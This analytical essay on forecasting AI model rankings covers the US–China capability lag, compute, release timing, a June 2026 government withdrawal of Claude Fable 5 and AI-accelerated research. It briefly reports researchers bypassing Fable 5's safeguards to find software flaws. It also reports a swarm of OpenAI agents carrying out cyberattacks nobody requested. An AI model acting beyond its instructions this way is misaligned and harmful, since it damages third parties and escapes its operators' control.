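*AI 2027* forecast China's lag in mid-2026 well, with an error of less than a month. China's lag was 3.4 months at the start of April 2025, and assuming it would stay the same until July 2026 would have been wrong by more than three months. *AI 2027* based its forecast on chips. It expected China to hold around 12% of the world's computing power for AI, enough for impressive work but not enough to keep up.

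Some luck was involved, since the lag fell to 4.4 months on 16 July, when Kimi K3 came out. The scenario also seems to count models that OpenBrain has not released, while the ECI figures cover public ones. If American companies' private models were further ahead, China's lag was longer than 6.6 months.

The range for American rivals was right for two of the four companies on 1 January 2026. By 1 July it was right for three, because Google, xAI and Meta were all between six and eight months behind Anthropic. OpenAI was less than a month behind, whereas the scenario assumed that one company would have a clear lead.

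The two-month figure for August 2027 depends on a hypothetical event, China's theft of an OpenBrain model in February 2027. The authors warn that their forecasts are much less grounded after 2026, when they expect AI's contribution to AI research to start having major effects on the pace of progress.

#### Forecasts that the lag would disappear

Predictions that China will catch up rarely specify a date and a measure. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists one of the clearer ones, that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard such as Arena or Artificial Analysis.

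No Chinese company was first on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of any month from August 2025 to October 2026, but Kimi K3 topped Arena's separate front-end coding ranking in July. Whether that counts depends on how "major leaderboard" is defined. State of AI also asks whether a Chinese model can hold first place "long enough to change market perception", which nobody can score unless the number of days is specified.

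The page cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the claim that the performance gap between the two countries has effectively closed. On the ECI, China was about four to nine months behind throughout the first eight months of 2026.

Traders' odds on a Chinese model in early 2025 were a forecast of the same event. So was scaling01's trend line, which gave a crossing date on the Artificial Analysis index but not on the ECI. Forecasting when a lag will reach zero is much harder than forecasting next year's lag, because a small change in either country's rate of progress moves the crossing point by years. If a six-month lag shrinks by one month a year, parity is six years away, but if it shrinks by two months a year, parity is only three years away.

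### What forecasting panels have asked

The cleanest test would be to ask the same people to forecast both the leader and the size of the gap for the same date. Panels of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) could do this, but the major surveys have mostly covered other subjects.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the fourth wave in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the eighth in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The fourth covered AI research and development, hiring, infrastructure and the value of technology companies, and the eighth covered the length of task that AI can complete. Task length is an aggregate measure because it concerns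 the best result, whoever achieves it. Company valuations come closer to identifying a leader, but the most valuable company may not have the best model. Neither report's introduction mentions which company leads or how far the others lag.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that AI forecasting as a whole also lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. The report is about when human-level AI will arrive, a question that may take decades to settle. Questions about the lag and the leader settle within months, so a panel could build up a useful record quickly.

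The informal forecasts of Kimi K3's ECI score come close to such a test, but the model already existed, and scaling01 and the others had other test results to work from. Forecasting a model's score six months before its release is harder.

### The case against trusting the lag

The strongest objection is that the historical range is too wide to be useful. At the recent pace, a four-month lag is about five points on the ECI, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. A fourteen-month lag is about 16 points, slightly more than the difference between o3 and Claude Fable 5. A government that knows only that China's lag will fall within that range doesn't know much about what Chinese models will be able to do.

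Different measures can also give different lags on the same day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks open models on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag it found was longest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and shortest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2.2 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 was only 3.4 months behind when it came out, while V4 Pro was more than eight months behind. A forecast that the lag would shrink could therefore be right on one index and wrong on the other.

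A long-run average also hides slow changes. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1. A forecaster who relied on the average since 2023 would have missed that growth.

Some of the lag's steadiness comes from how it is calculated. If Chinese developers reach each American level five months late and release a better model every three months, the lag will always be between five and eight months. A follower on a regular schedule will therefore look predictable, but forecasting its lag means forecasting that the schedule will continue. Averaging over a year or more smooths out the remaining movement.

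The capability gap can also widen while the lag stays the same. A seven-month lag amounted to 3.5 points when the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and it amounts to about eight points at 14 points a year. A forecast of an unchanged lag across that acceleration could have been exactly right even though the difference between the two countries' models more than doubled.

I think the lag is still useful despite these objections, but they mean that a lag forecast needs a named index, a rule for ties and a range. A single figure such as "seven months" is more precise than the record supports.

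### Hit songs and basketball leads

Other fields also have totals that are easier to predict than winners. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They showed some participants only the songs. They split the others among eight separate "worlds", where each person could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

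Popularity was always more unequal in the worlds where people could see the download counts, but which songs became hits varied from world to world. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. An observer could have predicted that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads without being able to say which.

The comparison with AI is limited. The uncertainty in the experiment came from people copying each other, while fixed tests don't depend on popularity and Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. The researchers also had eight runs to compare, whereas the AI race has happened only once, so nobody can check how often a different company would have led.

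Sport is a closer match, because the score is a measurement and the lead can change many times. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (*Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, 2015) modelled the difference between two teams' scores as a random walk, which moves up or down by chance at each step. They found that this described professional basketball well. A lead's safety depends on its size divided by the square root of the time remaining, as in the formula for two rivals when s grows with the horizon.

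If the gap between the leader and a rival moves like a random walk, the rival's chance of drawing level at some point before a given date is twice its chance of being ahead on that date. A rival with a 6% chance of being ahead on the date therefore has about a 12% chance of catching up before then. This is one reason why contracts on reaching first place at any time cost more than contracts on holding it on 31 December.

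Random walks also often produce long leads between equals. With two evenly matched sides, one leads at least 80% of the time in about 59% of contests. OpenAI held first place on 80% of the days from March 2023 to September 2026. Such dominance is less likely to arise by chance with more than two competitors, but OpenAI's record is still weaker evidence of lasting superiority than it looks.

The basketball analogy has limits. A game has a fixed end and dozens of small scoring events, while the AI frontier moves in a few large jumps and companies choose when to release their models. Unlike a basketball team, an AI company can also copy its rival by training on the rival's outputs. Copying helps followers catch up, so an AI lag should drift less than a random walk would.

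## Do computing power, money and talent predict who will lead?

Resources have predicted which companies and which country could lead, but not which company would lead. OpenAI probably had the most computing power of any AI developer at the end of 2025, but Anthropic, with about two-thirds as much, passed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in June 2026.

### The case for counting chips

AI models tend to improve when companies train them with more computing power, or compute. Compute also lets a company run more experiments and serve more customers. Money buys compute and attracts researchers, and a better model brings in more money. If nothing else mattered, the richest company would take and keep the lead, and we could forecast the leader by comparing how many chips each company has.

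OpenAI has made a version of this argument to investors, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had accused unnamed rivals of taking too much risk with their spending. taekim sided with OpenAI and expected Anthropic to suffer for underestimating demand.

The best public count comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of an Nvidia H100. The table adds each company's best ECI score from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

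| Company | Compute, Dec 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Best ECI score, 31 Dec 2025 | Best ECI score, 1 Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 155.07 | 161.71 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 153.06 | 157.12 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 149.97 | 162.48 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 133.03 | 155.16 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 146.91 | 156.15 |

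In December the companies ranked in the same order on compute and on score, except that xAI was ahead of Meta. By September Anthropic had gone from third to first. On 1 January 2026, picking the company with the most chips would have meant picking OpenAI, and so would assuming that the current leader would stay ahead, so the chip counts added nothing to the ranking. The compute estimates are also uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

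Compute predicted the ranking of companies below the top two even less well. On 1 September, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.33, slightly higher than the best models from Google, xAI and Meta. The companies in third to eighth place, three of them Chinese, were within 2.2 points of each other.

A forecaster also has to decide whether to count all the chips a company owns or only those its AI lab uses. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, around five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is more than any other company, yet Google had led the ECI for only about six weeks in total by September 2026. One possible reason is that Google DeepMind probably uses less than half of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest serves cloud customers and products such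 as recommendation systems.

AI developers don use all the compute they control to build better models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and the other half to serve around a billion users. At the end of the year, it had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic had less compute in total but could have matched that amount by devoting 73% of it to research, although its actual share isn't public.

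These counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's total computing capacity nine months earlier.

### How companies with less compute compete

Some developers stay within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) identifies three ways they could do it: inventing better algorithms, copying other companies' innovations, and training on the outputs of stronger models.

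Only better algorithms can put such a company ahead. Copying a rival's innovations or training on its model's outputs gives the company only what the rival already has. Copying also takes time. A company that learned every detail of a new model on release day might still need three months to train its own, and the frontier would advance by about 3.5 ECI points in that time. Copying can still help a company overtake its rivals, because once it has nearly caught up, it needs only a small discovery of its own to take the lead.

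Companies short of compute do make discoveries, and they have a reason to try risky ideas that could save compute. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a less compute-intensive way to train a model by trial and error.

But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions help large training runs more than small ones. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Epoch puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built the first reasoning models.

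Innovations can spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But big companies can copy small ones just as easily, especially when the small ones publish their models. Copying can therefore narrow the lead that comes from having ten times the compute only if the company with less compute gains more from it.

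Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the poorer company more, but it makes a small model look closest to the frontier on narrow tests. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%. The gap was wider on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5% and the smaller model 62.1%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA.

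Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one. The leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The measured lags give a rough check on how well compute predicts who leads. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute has what OpenAI had 20 months earlier. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about six months, so other factors must explain the 14-month difference. Copying and distillation probably account for much of it, but tuning to public tests may make the Chinese models look closer than they are.

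### Training compute and scores

A large training run doesn't guarantee a high ECI score. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train several models, along with its July 2026 ECI scores for them.

| Released | Model | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | Likely | 141.83 |
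| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 500 | Speculative | 147.10 |
| Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 4.8 | Likely | 144.95 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 66 | Speculative | 150.00 |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 | Confident | 140.55 |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.64 |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.38 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 | Likely | 149.73 |

Epoch estimates that xAI used 7.6 times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 2.9 points lower. GPT-5 came out a month later, but at the recent rate of progress that explains only about one point of the gap. The compute figures are weak evidence, because the two runs would be about the same size if Epoch's estimate were 2.75 times too high for Grok 4 and 2.75 times too low for GPT-5.

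Comparing Grok 4 with Qwen3-235B Thinking, released the same month, is safer because Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute. It scored only 2.2 points higher. Epoch thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

Differences in skill between companies can hide the effect of compute, which looks more valuable when the models being compared come from one company. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, two days before GPT-5. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scored 9.5 points higher. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI could draw on the same knowledge for both.

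Methods also improve. Kimi K2.5 beat Grok 4's score less than seven months later with about 1/86 of the compute. But by then, the best American model scored more than six points higher than Kimi K2.5.

The size of the final training run is also a poor measure of a company's resources, because AI developers spend most of their research compute on experiments.

### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Meta had ample resources and still fell far behind. At the end of 2025 it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but many of them ran recommendation systems for its feeds and advertising. Its best ECI score didn't improve for a year after Llama 4.

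Meta then spent heavily on AI researchers and compute. The spending helped it recover quickly but hadn't put it in the lead by August 2026. On Epoch's September scores, Muse Spark brought Meta back to 4.6 months behind the frontier in April, but Muse Spark 1.2 was about six months behind when it came out in August.

xAI had the least compute of the five companies, even though it may have carried out the largest training run in the table. In 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using in December 2025. Anyone who had counted those chips as an advantage for xAI would have been counting compute that later went to a rival.

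Anthropic is the clearest case against ranking companies by spending. It led the ECI in June 2026, although its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. That April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described Anthropic as disciplined and OpenAI as a ferocious spender, and cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened as a result.

Anthropic's fast-growing compute could still support the view that resources predict who will lead. The company spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter rate is close to $40 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

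The timing weakens that reply. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in February, before most of the increase in compute, and scaling01 estimated that it scored close to Claude Fable 5. The extra compute may do more to explain Claude Fable 5.2's record in November.

taekim's warning was partly right. Anthropic did need more compute and rented xAI's, possibly at well above the usual price. But the shortage didn't keep it out of first place.

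Success also brings in money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Claude was popular for coding but before Anthropic retook the ECI lead in June. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $105 billion by August. A company with a good product can therefore soon buy compute, so compute looks like a better predictor in hindsight than it was at the time.

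There is less evidence on talent. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grow 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's rapid hiring is consistent with talent driving its rise, but companies also hire because they are growing. News about individual researchers can also mislead, since Google was back near the top of the ECI soon after losing its chief scientist. Much of the work on Gemini 4 Argon may have come before that loss, however, so any damage could appear later.

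### Release timing

A company can take the lead only by releasing a better model, so the intervals between releases might help predict when the lead will change. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores to count each company's new bests from May 2025 to August 2026. A new best is a model that scored higher than all of the company's earlier ones.

| Company | New bests | Longest wait for a new best |
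|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 87 days |
| OpenAI | 7 | 131 days, and still waiting on 1 September |
| xAI | 5 | 223 days |
| Google | 4 | 175 days |
| Meta | 3 | 367 days |

Anthropic and OpenAI improved most often, which gave them more chances to take the lead. Their 13 completed intervals between new bests had a median of 56 days, and only one was shorter than four weeks. Nine of the 13 lasted between 50 and 75 days.

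That pattern predicted release dates better than improvements. Someone using it in spring 2026 would have expected OpenAI to improve on GPT-5.5 Pro by about 7 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. The new model briefly ranked first in Epoch's scores, but in the September data it was 0.65 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released two weeks later, also scored below the company's earlier best.

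Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI with Claude Fable 5, which it released 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. This was the only interval shorter than four weeks, and it was also the most important. A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic had nothing else ready after Opus 4.8 would have missed the change of leader.

Companies also watch each other's plans, so their release dates aren't independent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February 2026. Opus 4.6 missed the record by 0.09 points, while GPT-5.3 Codex beat it by more than a point. Correctly forecasting Anthropic's release date would not have helped predict which company would hold the record that evening.

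### What economic models of races predict

Economists have asked whether the leader in innovation tends to extend its lead or be overtaken. In *The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations* (1986), John Vickers considers two firms competing for one new technology after another. Each innovation goes to the firm willing to pay more for it, and how much a firm will pay depends on how much it would gain by winning.

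Suppose the leader is one step ahead. If it wins the next innovation, it will be two steps ahead. If the follower wins, it will overtake the leader and be one step ahead. The profits below are invented to show the two outcomes.

| Market | Profits if the leader wins (leader, follower) | Profits if the follower wins (leader, follower) | Leader's gain from winning | Follower's gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
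| Fierce price competition | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each firm keeps some customers | 5, 2 | 3, 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

When price competition is fierce, only the better firm makes a profit. The leader then has more to gain than the follower, so it outbids the follower and pulls further ahead. When both firms keep some customers, the follower can gain more by moving up than the leader can by extending its lead, so the follower overtakes the leader.

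In both rows, the firm that wins is the one whose victory gives the two firms the higher combined profit. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), Budd, Harris and Vickers study a race in which both firms choose how hard to work and chance affects the result. They also find that the gap between the firms tends to move in the direction that raises their combined profit, although other effects, including the cost of effort, can push it the other way.

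Frontier AI has so far resembled the second row more than the first. Anthropic went almost 21 months without leading the ECI, but it kept enough customers and investors to fund another attempt. Claude's strength in coding gave Anthropic a market even when OpenAI had the higher general score. If customers started choosing models only on price and general capability, the first row would fit better.

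The models also depend on how easily a follower can leap ahead. In the example, the follower goes straight to the newest technology. AI companies can often do something similar. Several, for example, built reasoning models within months of OpenAI. Leads would last longer if each follower had to repeat all of the leader's earlier work, if a company could invest only what it earned, or if its best AI models sped up its own research.

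Staying ahead for a long time doesn't by itself show that a leader is pulling away. Sutton's *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007) compares how long market leaders in Japanese industries kept their position over 23 years with what a model of random change would produce. A forecaster would need to make the same comparison before treating OpenAI's record as evidence that it is pulling away.

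### Chips, electricity and export controls

Resources are a clearer guide to which country will lead than to which company will. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Axios reported that the biggest data centre companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

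These figures fit America's unbroken lead, but we can't properly test from that lead whether they predict who will be ahead. A forecaster who knew nothing about chips and expected the leading country to stay the same would also have been right every time.

American export controls are meant to preserve this advantage by denying Chinese companies the best chips. Chinese developers can partly get around them by smuggling chips or renting computers abroad, and China is trying to make better chips of its own. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and that forecasting it beyond then was much harder. It quoted Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu, who suspected that the gap was "actually widening".

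That forecast is still unresolved, because the short lag when Kimi K3 came out in July may not last. A change in export policy could also matter more than any trend in the scores, and past scores are little help in predicting such a change.

China's cheaper electricity could become a bigger advantage if power becomes harder to get than chips. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and the company expects more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

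### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against an American model, and for almost three weeks that decision determined which company had the best model on the market. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5's launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

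Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in restoring access to its product.

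On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that exporting the models no longer required a licence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

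Epoch's list of leaders goes by release dates, so it keeps Fable 5 in first place from 12 June to 1 July. Counting only models that customers could use would put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first for those 19 days and raise the number of changes between companies up to September from nine to 11. GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.77 points behind, so most customers lost little general capability. But a forecaster who correctly predicted every company's chips, staff and release dates could still have named the wrong leader for that period by the second measure.

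## What could make the gap grow, close or stop being measurable?

AI that speeds up its maker's research could widen the gap, while copying by followers or a slowdown by the leader could close it. A lag measured in months would be slow to show either change. If the leader suddenly doubled its pace, the measured lag of a follower six months behind would stay at six months for the next half year. If the leader stopped, the measured lag could rise even as the follower caught up. Public scores would understate the gap if companies kept their best models private.

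### AI that speeds up AI research

A company with the best model can use it to build the next one, so its lead may grow. In its 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best 2025–26 models would be too far ahead to catch, and this is one way that prediction could come true.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

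To get this figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was, so Claude was judging its own importance. The figure is also a share of the work, and the tasks that people still lead may matter more to progress.

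Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code, about 80% by mid-2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The amount of code is more informative than Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates what that means for research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding:

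output per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research also needs computing power, which AI coding doesn't supply. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute the rest:

speed of research = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

So eight times the code might mean research runs 1.8 times as fast, but that depends on how useful the extra code is. Kwa's rough central guess is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same job, in which case the same formulas give a speed-up of 1.5. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

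A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October studying the pace of model improvement. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

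That estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Faster progress can also have more ordinary causes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic may simply have built a much larger model. Claude Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times the size. A company can make a jump like that once but can't repeat it every few months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration it measured, though it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered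 more in late 2025.

Faster coding may also help only up to a point. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher finishes a fixed project only twice as fast. METR, however, saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

For the gap between companies, the more important objection is that followers can use similar tools. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models, and Chinese developers have strong ones of their own, so followers' research should also speed up. But followers can't run as many copies. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the leaders' gains from this to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

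### When the lag itself widens

Suppose the leader's score has been rising by 15 points a year and a follower is six months, or 7.5 points, behind. The leader then doubles its pace to 30 points a year. The table compares a follower that stays at 15 points a year with one that doubles its pace six months after the leader.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Follower stays at 15 points a year | Follower speeds up six months later |
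|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 points, 6 months | 7.5 points, 6 months |
| 6 | 15 points, 6 months | 15 points, 6 months |
| 12 | 22.5 points, 9 months | 15 points, 6 months |
| 24 | 37.5 points, 15 months | 15 points, 6 months |

Suppose two developers improve at the same pace, one six months behind the other, and the leader then doubles its pace. Over the next six months the score gap doubles, but the lag stays at six months because the follower is still working through levels that the leader passed at the old pace. After that, the lag grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level. If the follower also doubles its pace six months after the leader did, the lag stays at six months and the score gap stays at twice its original size.

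Frontier progress may already have sped up. The best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, a rate of about 21 points a year compared with 14 or 15 before. Revisions to the scale may account for a couple of those points.

Spring 2027 will be a good test of whether China's lag is growing. To match Claude Fable 5.2 with a lag of six months, a Chinese model would have to score 174 by about 11 May. Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, so China's best score would have to rise by about 20 points a year, compared with about 12 points a year from DeepSeek-R1 to K3. If no Chinese model is close to 174 by the summer, the lag will have started to grow.

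### The leader–follower model

Whether followers speed up with the leader depends on how much they learn from it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model in which a follower has two sources of progress, its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. In the simplest version,

follower's progress per month = a + δ × G,

where a is its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A bigger gap leaves more to copy, so the follower speeds up.

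Gan separates the calendar lag, which is the lag as usually measured, from the catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG / a) / δ.

The catch-up time is longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. Gan takes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On those figures, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

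The simple version is easier to follow in ECI points, though Gan uses a different capability scale. A follower 7.5 points behind and rising by 15 points a year would gain 1.25 points a month, about 0.25 from its own research and 1.0 from diffusion. If the leader stopped improving, the follower would make up 5.2 points in the first six months and need another six months to make up the remaining 2.3.

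The same equation gives the gap that a leader and follower would eventually settle at. The table holds the follower's own research constant.

| Leader's pace | Share of the gap closed by diffusion each month | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 13% | 7.5 points | 6.0 months |
| 30 points a year | 13% | 16.9 points | 6.8 months |
| 15 points a year | 6.6% | 15.0 points | 12.0 months |
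| 30 points a year | 6.6% | 33.8 points | 13.5 months |

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the score gap but adds less than a month to the lag. Halving the rate of diffusion doubles the lag. If followers keep up in roughly this way, secrecy that slows diffusion would disrupt a steady lag much more than faster progress would.

The record only partly supports the model. With these settings, a frontier that rises by 6 points a year, as it did before September 2024, should produce a lag of less than four months, but China's lag at that time reached 18 months. Chinese developers were presumably worse then at both research and copying, so neither a nor δ is constant. Gan also describes the 80% as a product of the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

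### How knowledge reaches followers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the most direct way for a lagging developer to close the gap, and it takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude.

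Distillation alone usually isn't enough to produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. The follower also needs large-scale training by trial and error, for which it has to build its own practice environments and supply its own compute. If distillation matters a lot, followers' progress should slow some months after a leader stops selling its strongest model, and pick up again after the model is back on sale.

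Published methods also help followers catch up. Sometimes the most useful information is that something can be done at all, as with the first reasoning models. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't copy everything they need. If published methods are helping, followers should match a new technique quickly but take longer to match an advance that came mostly from more compute.

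Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, but these moves don't clearly favour followers. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, for example, while others go from poorer institutions to richer ones, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A steady net flow of senior researchers from the leaders to one follower, with a jump in that follower's scores a few months later, would be evidence that staff moves favour followers. It would be weak evidence, because a company that can afford to hire those people can usually afford more chips too.

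### A leader that slows down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His two reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were the speed-up from AI-assisted research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time. A rule that slowed every company equally would help preserve its lead.

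At the end of November Amodei announced some steps that Anthropic would take alone. Their terms are narrower than "slowdown" suggests.

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Current models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes, and more than 100 technical staff move to work such as alignment.
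- The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Anthropic didn't stop its research, and it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

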